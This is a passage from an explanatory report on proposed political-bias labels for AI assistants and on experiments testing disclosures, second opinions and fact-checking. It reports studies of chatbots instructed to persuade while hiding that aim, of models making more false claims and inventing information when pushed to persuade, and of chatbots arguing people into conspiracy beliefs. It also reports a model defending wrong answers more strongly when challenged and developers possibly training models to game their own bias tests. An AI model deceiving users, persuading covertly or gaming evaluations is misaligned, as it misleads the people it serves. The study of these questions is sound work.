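All these proposals concern the model. Another approach is to label the sources that an answer draws on.

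In January 2026, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left British think tank, called for "nutrition labels" on AI-generated news. According to *UK Thinktank Calls for "Nutrition Labels" on AI-Generated News* (2026), the labels would show whether the information in an answer came from peer-reviewed studies, professional news organizations or unverified user posts. AI companies would produce the labels under new regulation. IPPR put 100 news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and found that on average 34% of the journalism they cited came from a single news brand.

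NewsGuard's browser extension, which has shown ratings inside chatbots since May 2026, already does something similar without regulation. The company's reviewers score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether a site repeatedly publishes false claims, corrects its errors and discloses who owns it. The scores measure reliability rather than slant, and a site can check every fact and name its owner while running only the stories that help one party.

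Labels on sources and labels on models reveal different problems. A source label could have warned Michigan voters about the Kalamazoo Beacon, the site that promoted a single candidate while posing as local news, if a reviewer had already investigated it. But source labels can't show how an assistant uses good sources. Suppose an answer about the housing bill cites a government report, a national newspaper and a peer-reviewed study. All three would get good ratings, even if the assistant had picked out only the findings that favoured the bill. Source labels can even mislead users about the direction of a bias, as they might have with Truth Social's chatbot, which cited conservative outlets but gave left-leaning quiz answers.

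A model label based on a test in September, by contrast, can't account for the influence of a website that first appears in October. Someone using an assistant that searches the web therefore needs labels on both the model and its sources. Source labels don't help when the assistant answers without searching.

| Proposal | What users or buyers would learn | Who measures | Who sees it | What enforces it |
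|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order and budget office guidance | How the developer trained and tested the model, with bias results if the agency asks | The developer | The agency buying the model | Loss of the contract |
| FTC's proposed statement | Aims that users wouldn't expect | Nobody, since the company declares its own aims | Every user | Deception cases |
| Burtell and Mahmood | Intended values and neutrality test results | The developer | The public | A new law, or purchasing rules |
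| IPPR | The types of source behind a news answer | The AI company | Anyone reading the answer | New regulation |
| NewsGuard | The reliability of each site | NewsGuard | People who buy the extension | Nothing |

None of these would put a measurement of the model's slant next to its answers. The Political Nutrition Label that Fisher and colleagues proposed comes closer, because it would show a model's leanings on several scales, but someone would still have to supply the ratings.

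### What the developers' own tests measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, but neither company's tests produce quite the right numbers for a label.

OpenAI's test, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from a question in charged liberal language, through a neutral one, to a question in charged conservative language. Another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

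- dismissing the user's point of view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own;
- covering one side more fully than the other;
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models. The models stayed close to objective on neutrally worded questions and did worse on charged ones, most of all on charged liberal ones. OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias.

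The scores measure how large a bias is but not its direction. An answer that pushes a left-wing opinion gets the same score as one that pushes a right-wing opinion equally hard, so a user couldn't tell from the score which way to correct.

The 0.01% figure would also make a misleading label. In the Washington Post's test, 80% of the answers from a later OpenAI model contained only left-leaning arguments. The figures differ partly because OpenAI divided by all of ChatGPT's answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 50 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 0.5% of the political ones. That is still far below 80%, so most of the gap must come from the choice of questions, the Post's 30-word limit, the difference between the models, and what each tester counted as bias. A label with either number would badly misinform users unless it explained how the tester got that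 number.

Anthropic's November 2025 test measured consistency using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, the first request was to argue that the Democrats have the better health care policy, and the second was to argue that the Republicans do. Claude graded the answers, and a pair passed if both requests got similarly thorough and engaged replies. Anthropic tested its competitors' models as well as its own.

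| Model | Pairs treated even-handedly |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 96% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 89% |
| Meta's Llama 4 | 66% |

Anthropic used its own model to grade its rivals, which gives readers reason to be suspicious. But it got similar results with GPT-5 as the grader, and it published the test so that others could repeat it.

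Consistency is useful information on a label, but an assistant that writes equally good essays for both parties on request may still favour one when a user asks whether a bill is a good idea. The percentages also don't show which party's supporters got the worse answer in the pairs that failed. Grok came second in this test, but in other audits the direction of its slant has varied with the task.

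Developers can also train their models to do well on a test they designed. If they train an assistant on the published pairs, its score may improve more than its ordinary answers do. An outside tester could prevent this by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. Any tester would have to repeat the tests often, because both companies have released newer models since these results came out.

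### When the facts favour one side

A single left–right score on a label would also fail to distinguish slant from accuracy. *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (Rozado and Tetlock, 2026) addresses this by separating a model's viewpoint preferences (roughly, the positions it favours) from its epistemic integrity (roughly, how fairly it handles evidence).

Suppose Democrats and Republicans disagree about ten facts, and the evidence supports the Democrats on seven and the Republicans on three. An assistant that gets all ten right will side with the Democrats on seven, so a simple label would show it leaning left. An assistant that sided with each party five times would look balanced, but it must be wrong about at least two of the facts. If people used the label to choose between the two assistants, or to correct for the accurate one's apparent lean, they would end up knowing less.

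A better label would report the two qualities on separate lines. For questions of fact, it could give the assistant's accuracy when the true answer favours the left and when it favours the right. An assistant that scored 95% on one set and 80% on the other would be slanted in a way that matters, however many of its answers favoured each side. Questions of value, such as how much a city should spend on public housing, can't be checked this way, so the label could only show which arguments the assistant emphasizes.

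Testers could also directly measure how an assistant handles evidence. They could invent two studies with the same design and sample size, one finding that rent control reduces construction and the other finding that it doesn't, and ask the assistant to criticize each. If it found serious flaws in only one, it would be applying a double standard, and testers could see this without knowing whether rent control reduces construction.

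The distinction would change how users correct for bias. A user who learns that an assistant favours rent control but reports evidence fairly can accept its facts and discount its verdict. If the assistant mishandles evidence, the user needs to check the facts too.

### No neutral version to go back to

The most basic objection to the FTC's proposal is that companies have no unslanted model to depart from. *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), filed by Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains that a model fresh from its initial training can continue text but is a poor assistant and may ramble instead of answering. Post-training makes it useful, but requires developers to decide which answers are better. The advocacy groups compare an assistant to a search engine. Each fact a search engine returns may be right or wrong,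 but it makes little sense to call its overall method of choosing and ranking results "accurate".

Using a more representative group of raters in post-training wouldn't produce a neutral model either. Rozado and Tetlock warn, in a passage the three groups quote, that raters who mirror their society will pass on its current norms and assumptions.

This is a strong objection to any rule based on how far a company has strayed from the best possible answer. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, adds that many requests, such as one for advice about a marriage, have no best answer.

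The objection is much weaker against labels, because a label can measure slant from any stated reference point. Mapmakers measure height from sea level without claiming that sea level is the correct height for land. A label could likewise measure slant from the views of the average American voter, the positions of Sweden's parties, or an equal division of space between two sides. Users who think the reference point is itself too far left or right can allow for that if they know what it is.

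### Can the government require a label?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts have allowed mandatory disclosures in commerce if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", a test that the Supreme Court set in 1985 and that food labels easily pass.

The three advocacy groups argue that the FTC's disclosure would fail because it would require a company to declare that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy, which is a confession of belief rather than a fact about a product. They compare it to a hypothetical FTC order requiring newspapers to carry a permanent disclaimer about their ideological goals, and argue that such an order would be no different for an AI model.

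They don't oppose disclosure in general, and they think courts might accept a requirement to publish model cards or system prompts. A system prompt already exists in writing, so publishing it wouldn't require a company to take a position. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported at least some openness about system prompts. They are more cautious about making companies publish benchmark scores, because many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure or evidence that they measure it.

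Sayyed is more sympathetic to the FTC and thinks consumers deserve to know when a system has unexpected aims. He believes the agency could avoid the constitutional problem by asking only for an accurate, factual description in the company's own words. But he criticizes the FTC's choice of examples, which include "equity" and "left-wing ideology" but no right-wing equivalent. The FTC exempts some safety refusals and cybersecurity limits without explaining why consumers would expect those but not the others. Sayyed argues the same rule should cover every hidden aim unless there is evidence that consumers see them differently. He doesn't think the FTC's figure on how rarely people check AI answers provides that evidence.

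Under these arguments, the most useful line of a label is the hardest to defend legally. Publishing a system prompt is relatively safe, but users learn little from it about a slant that came from training. Users need a statement like "This assistant leans left on housing", which a company could easily call a contested opinion. A more careful version, such as "In this test, left-leaning arguments got 58% of the space", looks more like a fact, though someone still has to decide which arguments lean left. It isn't clear whether courts would accept this version.

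The problem does not arise if nobody forces the company to speak, as when an independent rater publishes its own label or the company volunteers one. A government can probably also require a label for the AI products it buys, and even the three groups concede that this may be lawful.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, cite a precedent involving Fox News, the kind of source people already correct for. In 2004, activists asked the FTC to investigate whether the network's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, refused because he couldn't judge the slogan without judging the news. Szóka and colleagues note that a 1922 encyclopedia promised impartiality in much stronger terms than AI companies do. They think the FTC should pursue only claims it can objectively disprove, as it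 did in a 1967 case against advertisements that said a book held the answer to any health problem.

Chatbot users may well need someone to tell them which way an assistant leans, whereas Fox's viewers knew which way the channel leaned without the FTC telling them. But that need doesn't by itself make the FTC the right body to inform chatbot users.

### The politics of the rater

Anyone who measures slant has political views, and those views can affect the result. This danger is greatest when a government does the rating. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, a free-market think tank, argue that the FTC could enforce its proposal only by comparing a company's stated ideology with what its model produces, so officials would have to decide whether the model represented that ideology properly. Purnell and Thierer are certain that future administrations would use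 this power against their opponents. The three advocacy groups also warn that a later FTC could use it against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

The agency's current structure adds to the worry. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz note that two Republican commissioners approved the proposal at the direction of an executive order, and that a president who can remove commissioners at will has considerable influence over them.

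Purnell and Thierer would leave disclosure to outsiders. They think tests such as the Washington Post's can inform users about an AI's politics, just as video game reviewers already tell buyers about a game's. But a reviewer plays the game that customers will buy, whereas an auditor may test a different version of the chatbot from the one a user has. Users also have to look for audits, and they may find several with conflicting results.

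Private raters face accusations of bias too. Republican officials have accused NewsGuard of treating conservative outlets unfairly, which the company denies. Less is at stake than with a government rater, because people can ignore a private rating or consult a competing one.

Raters can also design a test so that their own politics matter less. They could recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and publish each group's ratings separately, much as Hall and his co-authors reported how each party saw the models. If the two groups disagreed, the label could show both ratings and let users decide which to rely on.

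### A sample label

The label below is for an imaginary assistant, and **every value in it is invented**. "10 points left" means left-leaning arguments got 55% of the space and right-leaning arguments got 45%.

| Line | Sample entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Product | ExampleBot 4.2, free phone app, web search on |
| Test date | November 2–6, 2026 |
| Tester | An independent laboratory, with raters from both major parties |
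| Reference point | Equal space for each side's main arguments on US issues |
| Taxes and spending | 6 points left |
| Housing | 16 points left |
| Immigration | 10 points left |
| Crime | 3 points right, too close to zero to be sure |
| Often missing | On rent control, its effect on new construction |
| Matched requests | Equal help for both sides in 91 of 100 pairs |
| Accuracy on checkable facts | 94% when the truth helps the left, 89% when it helps the right |
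| Memory | Off. With memory on, answers moved 2 points towards the user's own party |
| Sources cited | 45% national news, 25% government, 15% local news, 10% advocacy groups, 5% unknown owners |

Someone who reads this disclosure before asking about a housing bill backed by the left would know that the assistant's praise is weaker evidence than it sounds, and that its criticism would be worth taking seriously. They couldn't calculate how much weaker the praise is, because the 16 points describe how the assistant divides its space, not how often it praises bad bills. The line about missing arguments may be more useful than the numbers, because it gives the user a specific question to ask next.

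Testers could already measure most of the lines about the answers. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's comparison with a debater's list of arguments shows how to find the topic scores and the missing arguments, though people from both sides should first agree on the lists. Anthropic's published method would supply the matched requests. The test would need to be large, because with only 100 pairs, a score of 91 is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%, so a rival that scored 94 might be no better. Testers can also measure accuracy now, but only for facts that both parties would accept once they saw the evidence.

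The line about memory is harder to write. The Princeton researchers showed how to measure an average shift using volunteers' own accounts, but no public label can show how memory changes the answers a particular person gets. An assistant could in principle make the same measurement for its own user and display the result. The company would then be testing its own product, and it would have to repeat each question many times.

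A tester can count the sources an assistant cites for a fixed set of questions, but people have to classify them, and partisan sites often hide their backers. The citations also don't show how much each source influenced the answer.

The label's product and date lines may be the hardest to keep accurate, because an unannounced change to the system prompt could put the whole label out of date. Developers could promise to announce every change that affects political answers. An outside tester could also ask the app a few hundred of the same questions every day and withdraw the label whenever the results changed by more than chance would explain.

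## Whether labels, second opinions and checking help

A label like the sample one is useful only if it brings readers closer to the truth, and making them more suspicious doesn't guarantee that. Suppose an assistant makes ten claims about a housing bill and eight are true. A user who believes all ten is right about eight. If a label makes the user reject three at random, the user will be right about only 6.2 on average. A label that led the user to reject only the two false claims would make the user right about all ten. Both labels make the user more sceptical, so an experiment that measures only trust or persuasion wouldn't show which label helps.

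### Ratings beside search results

Aslett, Guess and colleagues ran the most realistic test of a source label in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022). In May and June 2020, they offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension put green or red shields beside links in search results and social media feeds to show whether NewsGuard considered a news site reliable. Of this group, 95% installed the extension, and 80% still had it running in the final week.

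Later in June, 3,337 people judged ten widely shared statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. People with the extension believed both the false and the true statements as much as everyone else did. Browsing records from 968 participants showed no average shift from unreliable sites to reliable ones. The study was large enough to rule out even small average effects on beliefs.

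One likely reason is that few people needed the warnings. More than 65% of those with browsing records hadn't visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. People also spent little time where the shields appeared, with a median of a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

The warnings may have helped the people who needed them. Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability score of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% during the experiment and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the extension stopped working. But that tenth is only about a hundred people, and Aslett and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

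More people might need the warnings in a chatbot, because it can repeat claims from sites they would never have visited, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon. But by the time they see a red shield there, the answer already contains the site's claims.

### Left–right labels on news

NewsGuard rates reliability, while most proposals for AI labels concern political slant. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) tested a left–right label against five other indicators. In the study, 214 Americans read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. One group saw the label, which placed the outlet's politics on a five-point scale. The other groups saw the biased words highlighted, a gauge of how much of the wording was biased, one of three other indicators, or no indicator. To measure accuracy directly, the researchers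 then removed the indicators and asked everyone to click on the biased words in six new statements about abortion.

| What people had seen earlier | Share of biased words they found | Share of their clicks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 77% |
| Highlighted words | 37% | 82% |
| Gauge marked low, medium and high | 38% | 76% |

The left–right label made no clear difference. Only 28 people saw it, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and earlier experiments on such labels had mixed results. The test also didn't suit the label very well. Knowing that an outlet leans left may help a reader interpret its next article, but it doesn't teach anyone to recognize a loaded word in a different article, whereas highlighting gives people examples to learn from.

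The "correct" answers came from three researchers who marked the words separately and often disagreed before discussing them. Still, the result favours labels that point to something specific in the text over labels that only place the source on a scale. The closest equivalent on the sample label is the line about a missing argument. A developer could highlight loaded words in an assistant's answer, but could not use highlighting to show an argument the answer leaves out.

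Participants' own politics mattered more than most of the indicators. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at separating biased words from neutral ones when a statement leaned their way, though on a second measure of accuracy the effect was clear only for liberals. The seller's agents in the used-car experiment had the same weakness. A label could help most with sources on the reader's own side, but readers have the least reason to look at the labels on those sources.

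A label is itself a source, and people may not examine it closely. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that uses AI to label slant in news coverage. Most members of the public who tried it trusted its labels, even after learning that an AI had produced them. The experts who tried it were more doubtful. Seeing examples of labelled articles increased the public's trust, which is reasonable if people use the examples to judge the labels. But if most readers will trust whatever label they see, an inaccurate one could mislead many of them.

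### Notices on chatbots

The most common label on a chatbot is a line of small print warning that it can make mistakes. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a stronger warning in Germany in October 2023. They showed 508 people a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half first read a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that the quality of its answers might suffer.

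The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Excluding the 55% of participants who failed a question about what they had been told about the data didn't change the result. People's existing views of chatbots, and of nanoparticles in sunscreen, mattered far more.

Everything the chatbot said was correct, so if the disclaimer had worked as Greussing and colleagues expected, it would have made people doubt true information. So this result isn't simply a failure. A fair test would have included some false answers and checked whether the disclaimer made people doubt those more than the true ones.

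In a second experiment, 1,059 people read the same information from either a chatbot or a human scientist. They rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 versus 5.11 on a seven-point scale) and more objective. This counts against the idea that people automatically see machines as more neutral than humans. But the subject was sunscreen, and people might have rated a party spokesperson lower than a scientist.

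*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared two kinds of notice in live conversations about politics. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with an OpenAI model instructed to persuade them and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for.

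| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Nearly everyone who saw the plain label remembered it, but it made no difference because people already knew they had been talking to an AI. In every group, including the one with no label, 98% to 99% knew this. The European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this since August 2, 2026, and the result suggests that the requirement may make little difference either.

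The notice that worked gave people information they lacked. It halved the shift, but it isn't clear that this was an improvement. The same is true of Orchinik and Rand's warnings, which had a similar effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the notice reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, so people may have discounted strong and weak cases by much the same amount.

It would be more encouraging if disclosure weakened bad arguments and left good ones standing. *Just the Facts* (2026), a series of tests of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, offers some evidence of this. The conversations still worked when the researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade people, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation. The largest changes of mind were associated with factual arguments, not with rapport or storytelling. People can evidently still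 respond to good evidence when they know that an AI is trying to persuade them.

However, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings that ChatGPT favoured the other party made sound economic arguments less persuasive. Perhaps people examine an argument when told that the AI will argue against their theory, but resist it when told that the AI belongs to the other side. No experiment has compared the two warnings on the same subject, so this is a guess. If it is right, a political label could do more harm than a notice about a chatbot's instructions.

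None of the experiments covered here gave people a measured left–right score for an AI assistant and then checked whether their beliefs became more accurate. Supporters of political labels need this test more than any other.

### Who makes the disclosure, and about whom

The wording of a disclosure can change how people use it. In *Disclosures About Disclosures*, Taha and Petrocelli (2015) showed people an email from an insurance agent comparing two identical car insurance policies from different companies. The agent recommended one, citing better customer service. In some versions, the agent also disclosed that the recommended policy paid a higher commission. People discounted the recommendation after reading this disclosure, and discounted it more when the agent added that the law required it.

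An adviser who voluntarily discloses a bias can seem honest, and therefore more trustworthy, when people should be more careful. Telling people that the law requires the disclosure reduces this effect. Similarly, an AI company that voluntarily discloses that its assistant leans left might gain trust it doesn't deserve. A label from an outside tester would avoid this problem. But Taha and Petrocelli measured how much people discounted the advice, and discounting it more helps only if the advice is bad.

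Robertson's *Biased Advice* (2010) repeated the coin-jar experiment online to study accuracy. Participants guessed the value of the coins from small photographs, and their advice came from averages in the original experiment instead of live advisers. Disclosing a conflict of interest tended to help when the adviser knew little more than the guesser, and to hurt when the adviser knew much more. Disclosure could also hurt when a conflicted adviser gave unbiased advice, because people discounted good information.

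Both results suggest that labels on AI assistants would work poorly. An assistant usually has far more information about a housing bill than the person asking, so a user who discounts its answer has little else to rely on. A label that reports an average slant will also appear on many answers that have none. Robertson found that disclosure clearly improved people's guesses in one situation, when they could also consult an unbiased adviser. They could then respond to the disclosure by seeking that advice, rather than only guessing how much to discount the biased advice.

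### Asking another assistant

Access to an unbiased adviser affected people's accuracy more than anything else Robertson tested. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, so offering a second opinion may not be enough. If the second opinion comes from another chatbot, it may also share the first one's slant.

Suppose a party is going to win 49% of the vote, and three assistants all overestimate its share by 3 points because they learned from similar text. Their individual slants add a further 1, 0 and −1 points, so they forecast 53%, 52% and 51%. Averaging the forecasts cancels the individual slants and gives 52%, which is still 3 points too high. Asking thirty more assistants like these wouldn't help. The forecasts are also close together, which makes 52% look more reliable than it is.

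If the user replaces the third assistant with one that runs 3 points too low, the forecasts become 53%, 52% and 46%, and the average falls to 50.3%. The user also sees a 7-point gap between the highest and lowest forecasts, a warning that at least one assistant is badly wrong. The new assistant is no more accurate than the second and helps only because it is wrong in the other direction.

A shared slant does more harm when the assistants give verdicts instead of numbers. The partisan commentator in the first section called 95% of good policies and 70% of bad ones good, while the neutral commentator was right 85% of the time. The table shows what a user should believe if assistants that judge policies the way these commentators do all praise a housing bill that had a 50% chance of being good.

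| The assistants | After one praises the bill | After all three praise it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with unrelated mistakes | 85% | 99.5% |
| Partisan, with unrelated mistakes | 58% | 71% |
| Partisan, all making the same mistakes | 58% | 58% |

Consulting more assistants can increase a user's error. A user who mistakes one partisan assistant for a neutral one overshoots by 27 points. The overshoot grows to about 42 points if the user consults three partisan assistants that make the same mistakes and believes they are neutral and independent.

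Going with the majority can also mislead. If two of the partisan assistants praise the bill and the third criticizes it, and their mistakes are unrelated, the bill has only a 23% chance of being good. The criticism outweighs both endorsements because the assistants are slanted in the bill's favor.

Real assistants do seem to share many biases and errors. All six models in the Washington Post's test gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones, and four of the six in the Swedish study supported largely the same proposals. The overlap extends beyond politics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when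 they came from different companies.

People also tend to overlook such overlap. In experiments published in 2019, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate a number from several reports, some of which partly repeated the same information. Participants knew this and could have removed the repetition with simple arithmetic, but many treated the reports as independent. Chatbot users have a harder task because nobody tells them what two assistants have in common.

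A second assistant can still be useful for finding what the first left out. If three assistants each omit 30% of the important arguments, and their omissions are unrelated, someone who reads all three answers will miss only about 3%. If all three omit the same arguments, the reader will still miss 30%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. In the Post's test, Gemini covered both sides far more often than OpenAI's model did, so someone who had asked OpenAI's model would often have learned something from Gemini, even though both leaned left. A second assistant's answer is therefore more useful as a source of new arguments than as another vote.

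### Checking the claims instead of the source

Users who can't find out how an assistant leans could check its claims instead. If it says a housing bill will cost $2 billion, the official estimate will settle the matter, whatever the assistant's politics.

Checking is difficult because persuasive chatbots make so many claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models that were trying to persuade them, then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to use techniques such as storytelling or appeals to moral values was less effective. Across the instructions, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another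 0.3 points of persuasion on a 100-point scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the models' claims were accurate, but that accuracy fell as the models made more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They also estimated what the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would produce.

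| Average per conversation | All persuasive conversations | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that someone could check | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims (share × number) | About 1 | Between 6 and 7 |

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, apparently regardless of their accuracy, which suggests that few participants were checking, though they had no particular reason to. The models also dated from 2025 and were instructed to persuade, so an ordinary assistant today may well be more accurate.

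Checking 22 claims at two minutes each would take 44 minutes, but the conversations averaged only nine, so a few spot checks are more realistic. If 30% of the claims are false, a user who checks three at random has a 65% chance of catching at least one. That is useful for six minutes' work, though it leaves a 35% chance of catching none of the six or seven false claims in a conversation. The claims have to be chosen at random because people who check only the ones they dislike will miss errors on the side they favor.

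Where people check also matters. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that looking up a false story can make people more likely to believe it. One possible reason is that searching for the story's own wording can lead to other sites that repeat it.

Asking an assistant to check its own answer can also backfire. MIT Sloan describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who questioned a language model's suggestions for a business case. The model defended its original answer more strongly as they challenged it more, even when that answer was wrong. A user may take the longer defence as confirmation, but it isn't independent evidence because it comes from the same source.

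Going by whether an argument feels convincing doesn't help either. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly gave them a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could argue people into such beliefs as well as out of them.

Some people avoid this risk by refusing to engage with the argument. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) describe their analysis, led by Brown, of transcripts from an experiment in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories. Participants who resisted often judged the chatbot instead of its claims. One said, "I can't argue with a computer," one told the chatbot that it "can't distinguish nuance" and believes whatever anyone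 writes, and others said that liberals programmed all AI chatbots.

This dismissal protected false beliefs here, but it would also have protected people from a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory. One participant had a better objection because it concerned the evidence: official government sources weren't proof of openness. The chatbot could have answered that by citing non-government sources. Wardle and colleagues selected these remarks to illustrate kinds of resistance, so the remarks don't show how common each kind was.

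Checking an assistant's claims can fully replace knowing the source only when those claims are enough to settle the question. A user who wants to know whether a bill caps rent increases at 5% can read the clause without knowing who mentioned it. But whether the cap is a good idea depends on all the important evidence, including any the assistant left out.

Suppose there are ten good studies of rent control, of which four favour it and six don't. An assistant cites only the four that favour it and describes them accurately. A user who looks up all four finds no errors and becomes more confident that rent control works, while someone who checked nothing might have kept a few doubts. Checking has left the user further from the truth because the bias was in the choice of studies.

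The obvious remedy is to ask the assistant for the best case against its own conclusion, then check a few claims from each case. The user doesn't need to know which way the assistant leans to do this. Models will nearly always try to argue the other side, as they did in the Swedish study, though Anthropic's test of matched requests suggests that some won't argue both sides equally well. It is unclear how many people would bother to ask, and none of these experiments tested whether those who do end up with more accurate beliefs.
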